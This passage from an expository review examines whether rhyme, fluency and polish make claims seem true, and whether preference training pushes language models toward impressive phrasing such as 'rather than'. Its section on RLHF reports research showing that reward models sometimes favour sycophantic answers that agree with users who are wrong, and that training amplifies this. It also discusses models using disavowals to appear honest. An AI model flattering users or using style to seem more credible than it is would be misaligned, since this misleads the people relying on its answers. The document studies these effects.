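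| | Participants analysed | Concrete wording (1 to 6) | Abstract wording (1 to 6) | Effect size (dz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2010 | 46 | | | 0.48 |
| Replication, in person | 246 | 3.57 | 3.54 | 0.08 |
| Replication, online | 220 | 3.66 | 3.63 | 0.11 |

The effect size dz is the average difference between a person's ratings of the two wordings, divided by how much that difference varies from person to person. Neither new result was statistically significant, and both were clearly smaller than the original. However, they were in the same direction, and roughly pooling the two samples gives a difference just larger than chance would readily explain. Even if the difference is real, it is only 0.03 points on a six-point scale.

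This history is a reason for caution about research on phrasing in general. The original result came from a small sample and for years nobody independently repeated it, but other researchers cited it about a hundred times and applied it to subjects from political persuasion to eyewitness testimony. The effect of rhyme was smaller when researchers repeated the experiment in Croatia.

The choice between "more" and "less" seems to have a larger effect. People agree more readily with statements of the form "A is more than B" than with "B is less than A". In an experiment by Hoorens and Bruckmüller, people judged comparisons between men and women true 42 percent of the time when they were worded with "more" and 30 percent when they were worded with "less". Hoorens and Bruckmüller attributed the difference to fluency. Skylark (2021) tested this explanation in *More is easier?*, as part of nine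 experiments with a total of 5,643 people. A typical pair of statements was "Farming causes more environmental damage than manufacturing does" and "Manufacturing causes less environmental damage than farming does".

If ease of reading misleads people, a warning about it should help them discount it. Skylark gave such warnings in two experiments, and they made no meaningful difference. Reading times supported the fluency explanation better. Where people agreed more with sentences that used "more" than with those that used "less", they also read them faster, and the difference in speed statistically accounted for part of the difference in agreement. In another set of comparisons, the choice of word made no difference to belief and no meaningful difference to reading time.

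Skylark counts this as limited support and suspects that other mechanisms are also at work. One difficulty is that people may also read a sentence faster because they already find it plausible. Another is that the two wordings may differ slightly in meaning. Calling one person shorter than another suggests that both are short, while calling one taller implies little about the height of either. If "less" similarly suggests that both amounts are small, some readers may be rejecting that suggestion rather than the comparison.

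### Beauty mistaken for truth

McGlone and Tofighbakhsh proposed that readers sometimes equate a message's beauty with its truth. They called this rule of thumb the Keats heuristic, after the poet's line "beauty is truth, truth beauty". They did not think that ease of processing explained their results.

They also describe why a reader might need such a rule. To understand "Woes unite foes", she may picture a case that fits, such as two feuding brothers who come together to bury their mother. If nothing she knows contradicts the saying, it seems plausible. She could look for evidence to decide how plausible it is, but few people would bother for a proverb. With no known author to judge it by either, she has only lesser cues, such as how good the sentence sounds. The rule should therefore have the most influence on people who lack either the knowledge to judge a claim or the motivation to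 check it.

Pleasure affects persuasion in other settings. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh cite experiments in which people accepted a message more readily when it came with a snack, soft lighting or an attractive speaker. A rhyme's influence may be harder to notice than a snack's, because the rhyme is part of the words the reader has to judge.

The German ratings fit this explanation well, since people rated the rhyming proverbs as more beautiful and harder to understand. The choices people made in the same study fit it less well. They were less likely to pick the version with only rhyme than the plain version to persuade someone, even though the rhyming version was more beautiful and more succinct. Beauty was evidently not enough, and people may also want a sentence to sound finished. A long, loose sentence that happens to rhyme can sound like a failed attempt at a proverb. However, these choices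 are only indirect evidence about belief.

In *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)*, a warning about poetic qualities weakened the advantage of rhyme, which fits two explanations. People may have been relying on beauty, or rhyme may have made the sayings easier to process, in which case the warning could have let people discount that ease by telling them where it came from.

Ease and pleasure are also hard to separate because ease may itself be pleasant. Some psychologists argue that processing information efficiently is useful to an organism and so produces a mild good feeling. If so, pleasure would be one of the steps by which ease leads to belief, and the two explanations would partly overlap.

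In *Is it all about the feeling?*, Stump, Rummel and Voss (2021) tested whether a feeling lies behind people's belief in repeated statements. In their first experiment, 97 students judged the truth of new and repeated statements ten minutes after first seeing some of them, and again a week later. Just before each judgement, the researchers flashed a happy, sad or neutral face for 17 milliseconds, too briefly for the students to be sure what they had seen. The sad faces reduced the students' tendency to believe repeated statements more than new ones after a week, but not after ten minutes.

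In the second experiment, Stump and colleagues told some participants, falsely, that hidden images could affect their mood. Repetition then had less influence on these participants, perhaps because they attributed any pleasant feeling to the images rather than to the truth of the statement. Findings by Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) give less support to the idea that pleasant feelings make repeated statements seem true. Positive statements seemed truer than negative ones, but repetition increased belief in both kinds to a similar degree. All of these experiments used repeated statements, so they show at most that a good feeling can influence judgements of truth, not that good phrasing produces a feeling strong enough to matter.

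### Which lines do people remember?

The memory explanation works only if good phrasing makes people more likely to remember and repeat a line, and repetition makes them more likely to believe it.

The best-known evidence for the first part comes from film dialogue. In *You had me at hello*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Cheng and colleagues (2012) identified which lines in about 1,000 film scripts IMDb users had listed as memorable quotes. A line may be famous because of the actor or the scene, so they matched each one with an unlisted line that had the same number of words and was spoken by the same character at nearly the same point in the film, which gave about 2,200 pairs.

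Something in the wording itself does seem to mark out the memorable lines. Six people looked at pairs from films they had not seen and picked the listed line 78 percent of the time on average, when guessing would give 50. About 11,300 visitors to an online version averaged 72 percent. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues then compared the lines by computer:

| The memorable line of the pair has | Share of pairs |
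|---|---|
| Less common words | 61% |
| Fewer third-person pronouns, such as "he" or "them" | 64% |
| More uses of "a" or "an" | 57% |
| Fewer verbs in the past tense | 58% |
| More verbs in the present tense | 55% |

The last four figures exclude pairs in which the two lines did not differ. The memorable lines had grammar at least as ordinary as that of the others, so they tended to put unusual words into a familiar kind of sentence. They also depended less on context. A general statement in the present tense is easier to reuse outside its original scene than a line full of "he" and "did". Advertising slogans such as "Quality never goes out of style" depended on context even less.

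These tendencies are fairly weak. A program that used all of the researchers' measures together picked the right line 64 percent of the time. The researchers did not ask whether anyone believed the lines, and much film dialogue makes no claim that could be true or false. Still, two of their findings bear on belief. Memorable lines tended to use rarer words, which people generally process less easily, so a line can be memorable without being easy to process. The features that make a line usable outside its scene are also similar to those that make a scientific finding seem to apply more widely than it does, such as the change from past to present tense that Peters and Chin-Yee noted in AI summaries.

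### What repetition does to belief

The evidence for the second part is far stronger. Psychologists first reported the illusory truth effect, the tendency to rate repeated statements as truer than new ones, in 1977 and have confirmed it dozens of times since. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) cites a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, in which the effect was about half a standard deviation when the wording stayed the same. The effect also appears when researchers tell people that the source is unreliable, and when the statement contradicts something they know.

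Most experiments repeat a statement only once or twice. Hassan and Barber showed some little-known facts, such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, up to 27 times. Participants first rated how interesting each fact was every time they saw it. A week later, they rated the truth of the same facts and some new ones on a scale from 1 to 6. The two experiments had 51 and 57 participants after exclusions.

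| Times shown a week earlier | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (new) | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | |
| 5 | 4.49 | |
| 7 | 4.49 | |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | | 4.72 |
| 27 | | 4.87 |

Hassan and Barber describe the relationship as logarithmic, which means that for a statement shown n times before, with a and b as constants:

rated truth ≈ a + b × log(n + 1)

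Each further repetition adds less than the one before. A logarithmic curve fits the ratings better than a straight line, but the ratings level off even sooner than they would on that curve. In the second experiment, one earlier showing added 0.62 points, and the next 26 together added only 0.61. The first showing therefore accounted for about half of the total gain, compared with about a fifth on a logarithmic curve. So a line can benefit from repetition without becoming a catchphrase, and much of the advantage may come from hearing it a second time.

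Repetition can also lower belief in a claim. In one experiment that Hassan and Barber describe, a newspaper interview repeated, up to seven times, the claim that microcredits had reduced poverty. Repetition tended to raise belief, but it also made readers suspect that someone was trying to persuade them, and that suspicion lowered belief.

Researchers still disagree about why repeating a statement makes it seem truer. Unkelbach and Stahl (2009), in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, distinguish two sources of the effect. People may consciously recollect the statement, or they may only find it easier to process. A third idea is that a statement seems true when its parts fit with what is already in memory. Vogel and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people who had read "Othello was the last opera of Verdi" responded faster to "Falstaff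 was the last opera of Verdi", but believed it less. If speed alone produced belief, they should have believed it more. Vogel and colleagues reply that response time reflects both ease of seeing and ease of understanding, and that only ease of understanding should matter much for whether a statement seems true.

Memory cannot explain the main results on rhyme, because the sayings were unfamiliar and participants saw each one only once. Repetition can strengthen belief in a rhyme only later, after people have quoted it to each other. Nobody seems to have tracked a set of claims to test whether better phrasing leads people to repeat them more, and whether that repetition then increases belief.

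### Which explanation fits figures of speech?

That leaves ease and pleasure as explanations for the effect on a first reading. The most useful evidence for choosing between them comes from the main experiments by Vogel and colleagues, who asked whether all kinds of ease affect all kinds of judgement. They varied both print contrast and repetition, and asked people to rate statements either for truth or for how pretty they looked. They paraphrased the repeated statements so that the meaning was repeated but the look was not. For example, someone who had read "The second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag" might later see "Brobdingnag was the second place Gulliver went to in his journeys".

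The first experiment had 264 participants and the second had 102. In the second, participants learned which judgement to make only after the statement had disappeared, so they could not ignore its meaning when they were going to rate its look. The figures are the points each change added on a six-point scale.

| | Truth, experiment 1 | Truth, experiment 2 | Beauty, experiment 1 | Beauty, experiment 2 |
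|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated meaning | +0.43 | +0.82 | No significant effect | +0.16 |
| Clear print | +0.10 | +0.24 | +1.00 | +1.28 |

Repetition mainly affected judgments of truth, and the legibility of the print mainly affected judgments of beauty. Vogel and colleagues conclude that people give most weight to the kind of ease that seems relevant to the question. For judgments of truth, that is how easily they grasp the content, though how easily they see the letters still has a little influence.

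These two experiments did not test figures of speech, but rhyme seems more like clear print than like repetition. It is a surface feature that strongly affects how beautiful a statement seems and has a small effect on how true it seems. In the Croatian replication, rhyme raised truth ratings by 4 percent of the scale's range. In the two experiments here, clear print raised them by 2 and 5 percent, and repeated meaning raised them by 9 and 16 percent. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different materials and different people.

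Pleasure therefore seems the best explanation for rhyme's effect on credibility, and ease of sound is one likely source of that pleasure. It explains how rhyming sayings can gain credibility without becoming easier to understand, and it doesn't assume that anyone has met them before. The evidence is circumstantial, though, because separate studies measured beauty (Menninghaus and colleagues) and belief (McGlone and Tofighbakhsh). If the Keats heuristic is right, the sayings that lose the most beauty when reworded should also lose the most credibility, but these studies did not test that.

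Antimetabole may need a different mix of explanations, because repeating a word can also make a sentence easier to follow. Tricolons and closing aphorisms could work in other ways, and the experiments on rhyme are a poor guide to either.

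## When is good phrasing evidence that a claim is true?

Good phrasing can be evidence that a claim is true if true claims are well phrased more often than false ones. People judge whether fruit is ripe by its colour in the same way, which works as long as ripe fruit tends to look different from unripe fruit. When the condition holds, it can be reasonable for a reader to believe a sentence partly because it is pleasant or easy to read.

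### Most familiar statements are true

Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, defend the habit of trusting claims that are easy to process. They use the philosopher Alvin Goldman's standard, which counts a belief as justified if the mental process behind it produces true beliefs often enough. For Reber and Unkelbach, that means people who rely on ease must be right more often than chance, or more than half the time.

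To find out whether they are, the two psychologists use Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence:

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(fluent | true) is the share of true statements that are easy to process.

Reber and Unkelbach focus on fluency that comes from repetition. They assume that repetition makes a statement easier to process whether or not it is true. P(fluent | true) and P(fluent | false) are then equal, so the probability that a fluent statement is true is P(true), the share of true statements among all those a person has come across. If that share is above half, a fluent statement is more likely to be true than false.

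Reber and Unkelbach give several reasons to think that well over half of the statements people encounter are true. There is one correct figure for the height of the Great Pyramid and any number of wrong ones, so people should encounter the correct figure more often than any particular wrong one. Speakers mostly say what they believe. Researchers who checked cancer information on Wikipedia and in a professional database found errors in less than 2 percent of it. Reber and Unkelbach make an exception for advertising and political campaigns, where people may repeat false statements on purpose.

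Better than chance is a low bar, though. Suppose 90 percent of the statements a person has come across are true, and she judges 60 percent of them true, about the rate in an experiment by Unkelbach and Stahl. Reber and Unkelbach calculate that she will be right 58 percent of the time. If she believed every statement, she would be right 90 percent of the time.

A bigger problem with applying the argument to phrasing is that ease contributes nothing to it. Once the two percentages cancel, a fluent statement is exactly as likely to be true as the average statement the person has encountered. Reber and Unkelbach also leave out statements that people encounter for the first time, as they often do when they ask a chatbot a question. Justifying trust in good phrasing requires a reason to expect such phrasing more often in true claims than in false ones.

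### Rewriting until it sounds right

The programmer and essayist Paul Graham (2025) gives one reason in his essay *Good Writing* to think that well-phrased claims are more likely to be true. While laying out his first book, he sometimes had to rewrite a section because it ran one line too long for the page, and he always liked the new version better. He compares this to shaking a bin of objects, where the shakes are arbitrary but gravity only lets the objects settle more tightly. Similarly, he thinks a writer reworking an awkward passage will never accept a version that is less true, so any change in the ideas is an improvement.

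Graham also argues that writers notice mistakes more easily when their prose is easy to read. He rereads some parts of an essay 50 or 100 times, checking whether anything seems wrong.

Graham limits these claims to writing in which the author is working out ideas. A scientist writing up an experiment may describe good ideas badly, and so may a textbook author explaining other people's ideas. Liars can also write beautifully, by reasoning well from a false premise. Graham therefore concludes that good-sounding prose is more likely to be internally consistent, and that consistency leads towards truth only if the writer is honest. He is more confident that clumsy writing usually gets the ideas wrong, although his exception for scientific papers counts against that.

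Graham's evidence is his own report that he never has to choose between the sentence that sounds best and the one that expresses the idea best. The phrasing effect could also explain this experience, because a writer who improves the sound of a sentence may feel that he has improved the idea even when he has not.

Even if Graham is right about essays, his argument gives little reason to trust a claim because it uses a figure of speech. He concedes in a note that a severe constraint, such as alternating words of one and two syllables, would make the ideas worse. Rhyme is also a severe constraint. And a chatbot's explanation of a disease or a tax rule is much like a textbook's, and Graham says his argument doesn't apply to textbooks.

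### A feeling that ends the inquiry

In *The Seductions of Clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2021) suggests that people use the feeling of clarity as one signal that they have thought enough about a question. They need some such signal because nobody has time to investigate every question fully. People who are confused tend to keep thinking until the matter seems clear. Anyone who can make a claim feel clear without helping people understand it can therefore get them to stop before they find its flaws.

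Nguyen reports Reber and Unkelbach's conclusion that ease is a good guide to truth where most statements are true, and replies, "But that heuristic can be gamed." Manipulators have an advantage over honest people, who have to fit their account to the facts. He compares them to restaurants that can make their food tastier because they don't care whether it is healthy. One of his examples is the conspiracy theory, which offers a quick explanation for every event and even for its critics' objections. Another is the numerical score, such as a grade average, which can make the quality of an education seem simple to judge.

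Nguyen points out that an excellent pastry shop is a hostile environment for someone trying to eat well. A developer who only wants pleasant, readable answers could cause similar harm without intending to. Nguyen expects the problem to be worst where mistakes are hard to see. A mistaken moral view, for example, has no result as obvious as the bridge collapse that shows engineers their theory is wrong.

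Nguyen allows that ease alone may seem too weak to end an important inquiry. He thinks a fuller feeling of understanding, in which everything seems to connect, is more likely to end one. An aphorism at the end of an answer might give readers some of that feeling because it seems to draw the whole answer together. But Nguyen offers his account as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work, and nobody he cites tested whether aphorisms have this effect. Nie (2024) similarly argues in *The dark side of clarity* that when something seems clear, that experience can sometimes compel people to believe it.

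Nguyen disagrees with Reber and Unkelbach less than their titles suggest, since they all think that how well ease of understanding indicates truth depends on a person's surroundings. Nguyen adds that a reader who stops at a polished answer misses whatever she would have learned from the next source, however likely the answer is to be true.

### How much is polish worth?

The same theorem, with "polished" in place of "fluent", gives the value of good phrasing as evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader gives a claim a 60 percent chance of being true before she notices its wording. The claim comes either from a writer who polishes 50 percent of his true claims and 30 percent of his false ones, or from a language model that polishes 90 percent of both.

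| Per 100 claims (invented) | Writer | Model |
|---|---|---|
| True and polished | 30 | 54 |
| False and polished | 12 | 36 |
| True and plain | 30 | 6 |
| False and plain | 28 | 4 |
| Chance that a polished claim is true | 30/42 ≈ 0.71 | 54/90 = 0.60 |
| Chance that a plain claim is true | 30/58 ≈ 0.52 | 6/10 = 0.60 |

Polish is a reason to raise the probability that the writer's claim is true from 0.60 to 0.71, but it is no reason to change the probability for the model's claim. A reader who is used to writers like this one, and who also moves to 0.71 when she reads the model's polished claim, overestimates the probability that it is true by 11 percentage points.

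The number that matters is the likelihood ratio, which is the share of true claims that are polished divided by the share of false claims that are polished. For the writer, it is 50/30, or about 1.67. Multiplying the odds before by this ratio gives the odds after:

(0.60 / 0.40) × 1.67 ≈ 2.5

Odds of 2.5 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 0.71. For the model, the ratio is 1, so the odds stay the same. They would also stay the same if the model polished only a tenth of its true claims and a tenth of its false ones.

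A ratio of 1 gives no reason for distrust either. Someone who lowers her estimate to 0.50 because a sentence sounds too slick is 10 points too low. Nguyen recommends suspicion of ideas that are a little too pleasant and effortless, but he means investigating them further, which a reader can do without lowering her estimate.

Most fluent statements can be false even when true statements are much more likely than false ones to be fluent. Reber and Unkelbach include a reviewer's example of this in a footnote. In the example, only one in 1,000 of all possible statements is true, and a third of the true statements are fluent, compared with one in 1,000 of the false ones. True statements are therefore over 300 times as likely to be fluent, but a fluent statement has only about a one in four chance of being true.

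### When polish costs almost nothing

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 that a signal can be informative if it takes effort but less of it for able people, because they will then send it more often. Polished prose may have worked this way for human writers, because it takes time and is hard to write without understanding the subject. A language model can polish any claim, true or false, in seconds, which is the main reason to expect the likelihood ratio of its good phrasing to be close to 1.

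Job applications show what can happen when good writing no longer takes effort. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short written proposal and a price. It scored how closely each proposal was tailored to the job. Before language models were in wide use, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less, when most prices were between $30 and $250. Employers had good reason to prefer these workers, because tailoring reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job successfully. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted successful completion. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to take less effort.

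Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied how employers on the same site reacted to that tool. After it arrived in April 2023, the correlation between tailoring a letter and hearing back from an employer fell by 52 percent. It also fell for letters that workers wrote without the tool, which employers had no way to identify. A careful human writer's polish could lose its value in the same way if readers can't tell it from a model's.

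Employers gave more weight to workers' past records instead, and those with recent hiring experience changed the most. Readers can evidently learn to discount a signal that has become easy to produce. But an employer sees dozens of applications for a job and later finds out how the work went, while someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom may never learn whether the answer was right. Tailoring also depends on what a letter says about the job, so these results are only an analogy for phrasing.

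*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The researchers measured how complex the writing was from the length of its sentences and words, and used software to detect which papers had probably been written with help from a language model. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to end up in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if the software had not detected a model's help, and less likely if it had. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same pattern.

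If polish and truth were related in this way, the likelihood ratio for model-assisted text would be below 1, and polish would be a reason for doubt. But a published paper isn't necessarily true, and long words in long sentences are close to the opposite of an aphorism. Kusumegi and colleagues also say that they can't establish cause and effect. For example, researchers with weak results may have let the model rewrite more of the paper. The reversal also doesn't mean that papers written with a model's help are worse overall. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), an analysis of 69,209 articles on health informatics, suggests that such help is not simply a marker of lower quality.

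### Better models may also write better

A good reply to the argument from cost is that a more capable model may both know more and write better, in which case polished text would come more often from the more accurate model. In a second invented example, two models make 100 claims each. The strong one gets 80 right and polishes 90 percent of its claims, whether or not they are true. The weak one gets 50 right and polishes 30 percent, also regardless of truth.

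| Invented numbers | Strong model | Weak model | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished claims that are true | 72 of 90 (80%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 87 of 120 (73%) |
| Plain claims that are true | 8 of 10 (80%) | 35 of 70 (50%) | 43 of 80 (54%) |

Someone who finds one of these claims without knowing its source has a reason to trust it more if it is polished, because it probably came from the strong model. Once she knows which model wrote it, the polish is no further evidence. Someone who asks a particular chatbot a question already knows the source. She may be right to believe 80 percent of the strong model's claims, but the reason is its record of accuracy, which applies equally to its plain sentences. Polish would also stop being evidence for people who don't know the source if weak models learned to write as well as strong ones.

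Fluency and accuracy can be positively related across a whole collection of texts but negatively related among versions of the same text, a pattern called Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (Lim, Vylomova and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in human ratings of machine translations. Across the whole collection, more accurate translations were also more fluent, with a correlation of 0.39. Among translations of the same sentence, the more fluent ones were usually less accurate. For "I issued you a refund of the book", the most natural German version used the ordinary verb for "gave", which is less exact than "issued". The most accurate version used the right verb but in a stiff, formal tense.

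Accuracy here means faithfulness to the original sentence, and the competing translations came from different systems, so this is not a test of one model's claims. But a writer turning a finding into an aphorism makes a similar choice among several wordings of one idea, and may drop "some people" because the sentence sounds better without it.

### True and false answers from the same model

The most direct test would be to collect many claims from one model, rate their phrasing, check which are true, and compare the ratings of the true and false claims. Little research of this kind exists, and the closest studies measure something other than how well claims are phrased.

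Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, gave 14 models questions with correct answers of only a few words and told them to be as concise as possible. They counted any response longer than three tokens as verbose. When asked for the size of a dataset of 3,029 items, one model replied "It is very large". On questions about research papers, verbose responses scored 27.61 percentage points lower than concise ones. The score measured only how much of the correct answer appeared in the response, so length itself could not lower it. Verbose responses also had greater uncertainty, measured from the models' own probabilities or from how much their repeated answers varied.

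So the style of an answer can indicate how accurate it is, even among answers from the same model. But Zhang and colleagues measured padding and evasion in very short answers, and the models they tested are now old. Their result does not show whether a model's well-turned sentences are more or less accurate than its plain ones.

*Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024) compared false or unsupported replies with accurate ones in three collections of dialogue. It used a program trained to recognise stories to score each reply from 0 to 1 on how much it resembled one. The false replies scored higher in all three collections, but the gap ranged from 0.10 to only 0.02. This is weak evidence about good phrasing in model outputs, because people wrote many of the replies, and a reply can resemble a story without being well phrased.

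The ratio for a particular model could be above or below 1. A model learns its phrasing from human writing, and people may have found neat wordings for many well-established facts, so some of the model's best-phrased sentences could also be its most reliable. But people have also found neat wordings for mistakes, such as "Lightning never strikes the same place twice".

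## Does training teach models to favour impressive phrasing?

A language model can pick up neat wording just by imitating the human writing in its training data. But some models use certain figures of speech many times as often as people do, which imitation alone doesn't explain. One suspect is preference training. The proposed chain has three steps:

1. Raters comparing two answers are slightly more likely to pick the one that contains a certain figure.
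2. The reward model learns to predict these choices, so it gives answers with the figure slightly higher scores.
3. Training pushes the language model towards high scores, and the figure becomes much more common.

The resulting answers would mislead readers only if readers also trusted them more than they should. Researchers have tested all of this, but rarely with the same figure of speech or the same model.

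### How a slight preference could become a habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics of the last step in the chain. They studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong, but the same algebra applies to any trait that an answer either has or lacks. For an idealised version of training, their result amounts to:

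odds of the trait after training = odds before × (M_with / M_without)

Among the answers the model would have given before training, M_with is the average of e^(βr) over those with the trait, and M_without is the average over the rest. Here r is the reward model's score, and β measures how strongly training favours high scores over staying close to the original model. If the trait adds the same amount d to every answer's score, the ratio M_with/M_without is e^(βd).

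Suppose raters prefer an answer with a closing aphorism to an otherwise equal answer 55 percent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that is a lead of about 0.2 points. If 10 percent of the model's answers ended with an aphorism before training, 12 percent will do so afterwards when β is 1, and 45 percent when β is 10. A weak preference among raters could therefore produce a model that ends almost half of its answers with an aphorism.

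This effect has limits. A model that almost never used the figure before training will still use it rarely, because multiplying tiny odds by seven leaves them small. Scores also vary from answer to answer, and when β is large, a few plain answers with exceptionally high scores can outweigh the figure's small average advantage.

Shapira and colleagues tested their prediction on sycophancy. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, collected 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then had a language model write several responses to each question and kept only the highest-scoring one. As they chose from more responses, agreement became more common on the questions where agreeing responses had scored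 higher, and less common on the rest.

So training can increase at least one trait that raters reward. Length is another well-documented example, since raters prefer longer responses and training makes responses longer. Neither result shows that training also increases the use of figures of speech.

### The rise of "rather than"

The most detailed evidence on a single figure concerns the form of antithesis that uses "rather than". Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, counted it in research papers on natural language processing (NLP), the field to which language models belong. They compared 4,744 papers from 2019, before researchers commonly wrote with a model's help, with 1,821 from the first nine months of 2026. The share of papers that used the phrase at least once rose from 36 to 94 percent. Some related wordings became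 rarer over the same period:

| Wording | Uses per 1,000 words, 2019 | Uses per 1,000 words, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "X rather than Y" | 0.134 | 0.993 |
| "X, not Y" | 0.049 | 0.201 |
| "not X but Y" | 0.097 | 0.126 |
| "not only X but Y" | 0.079 | 0.119 |
| "instead of" | 0.165 | 0.105 |
| "as opposed to" | 0.025 | 0.007 |

The figures for "X, not Y" understate the change. The researchers found the phrases by simple text matching, and when they had a model check a sample, only 38 percent of the 2019 matches were real examples of the construction, compared with 94 percent in 2026. The corrected figures show that it became about ten times as common.

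Topics and habits in the field also changed over those seven years, so the rise alone doesn't prove that language models caused it. For a more direct comparison, Zamaraeva and colleagues gave models the titles and abstracts of real papers and asked them to write the papers. None of the instructions contained an antithesis.

| Writer | "Rather than" per 1,000 words, 2019 titles | "Rather than" per 1,000 words, 2026 titles |
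|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.11 | 1.06 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 1.62 | 1.80 |
| GPT-6-sol | 1.98 | 2.24 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 1.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.72 | 1.06 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 1.03 |

The OpenAI models worked from 400 papers and the Claude models from about 90 of them. The original authors used the phrase at similar rates in both sets (0.07 and 1.11). GPT-6-sol used it 18 times as often as the people who wrote about the same topics in 2019. GPT-4o, released in 2024, used it no more often than they did, although its papers were less than a quarter of the requested length. OpenAI's models therefore seem to have started overusing the phrase after GPT-4o.

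The pattern also appears outside research papers. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite Druck and colleagues' large comparison of web articles, in which GPT-6 Astra used similar corrective wordings about 12 times as often as people did. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, a 2026 study of scientific writing, also found that models tend to use more negations than human authors. However, the linguistic features in that study together explained only about 6 percent of the variation between human and model text.

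Most uses of "rather than" are useful and unremarkable. In "We report medians rather than means", the writer states which of two sensible options they chose. The phrase serves to impress readers when nobody would want the rejected option, as in "meaningful signals rather than artifacts". Zamaraeva and colleagues had GPT-6-sol rate how favourably writers presented each side of the contrast. It rated the rejected option as disparaged in 42 percent of uses from 2019, 55 percent from 2026 and 73 percent from GPT-6-sol's own papers. The Claude models used the phrase often, but their uses were no more disparaging than those of the original authors.

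### What raters and reward models prefer

Zamaraeva and colleagues searched four public datasets of raters' choices to see whether raters reward the figure. Developers have used all four datasets in preference training. The researchers estimated how much a wording changed a response's odds of being chosen, after adjusting for length. An odds ratio of 1.24, for example, would raise a response's chances from 50 percent to about 55 percent.

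| Wording in the response | HelpSteer2 (rated by people) | HelpSteer3 (rated by people) | UltraFeedback (rated by GPT-4) | Tülu 3 (rated by GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "X rather than Y" | 1.37 | 1.24 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| "instead of" | 1.23 | 1.31 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| "not only X but Y" | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| "not X but Y" | 1.06 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| "X, not Y" | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 0.90 |

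People favoured responses containing "rather than" in both datasets they rated, GPT-4o favoured them slightly, and GPT-4 showed no preference. This fits the first step of the chain, but it doesn't show that raters liked the wording itself. Responses that draw careful distinctions probably contain more contrasts, and raters may have chosen them for the distinctions.

The preferences also don't match which wordings spread. "Not only X but Y" raised a response's odds of being preferred in all four datasets, yet it became only about 50% more common in NLP papers. The people who rated HelpSteer3 favoured "instead of" at least as much as "rather than", yet "instead of" became rarer. If raters' general taste for contrast had driven the change, "not only X but Y" and "instead of" should both have spread widely. Commercial developers train on their own unpublished data, which may reward different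 wordings.

In a more controlled test, the researchers took 424 sentences from real papers and changed only the "rather than" clause. They made two altered versions of each sentence, one without the clause and one that replaced it with a clause of about the same length that drew no contrast. For instance, "We report medians rather than means" (an invented example) might become "We report medians" and "We report medians for every group". Four open reward models then scored the original and both altered versions as possible continuations of the previous sentence in the paper.

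| Reward model | Original minus shortened version | Replacement minus shortened version | Original minus replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.54 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.46 | 1.33 | 1.13 |

All four models gave higher scores to the sentences with the clause. The replacement clause, which had no contrast, produced 54 to 70 percent of the gain, so that share came from the added text. The rest was statistically significant for every model, and differences in how positive the sentences sounded did not explain it. If these scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the remaining difference would give the original sentence a 56 percent chance of being preferred to its replacement with the smallest model, and a 76 percent chance with the Llama model.

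The remaining lead may not be a reward for antithesis. The original author chose the "rather than" clause to fit the paper, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the replacement to fill a gap, so the original may make a better point. Zamaraeva and colleagues acknowledge that one replacement per sentence can't separate the effect of the contrast from that of the clause's content. It would help to test several replacements for each sentence, including some that express the same contrast in other words. The four models also all belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, so they may share a bias that other reward models lack.

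### Asking a model to be honest

Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that the figure spreads because it makes a writer seem careful. In some uses, which they call disavowals, writers name a stronger claim and decline to make it, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". A model could learn this as an easy way to appear honest or modest, whether or not the stronger claim was worth considering.

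UltraFeedback can be used to test part of this idea. It collected about 256,000 responses from various models, adding a principle such as helpfulness or honesty to each model's instructions. Because the principle was chosen at random, any difference in wording between responses given under different principles is an effect of the instruction.

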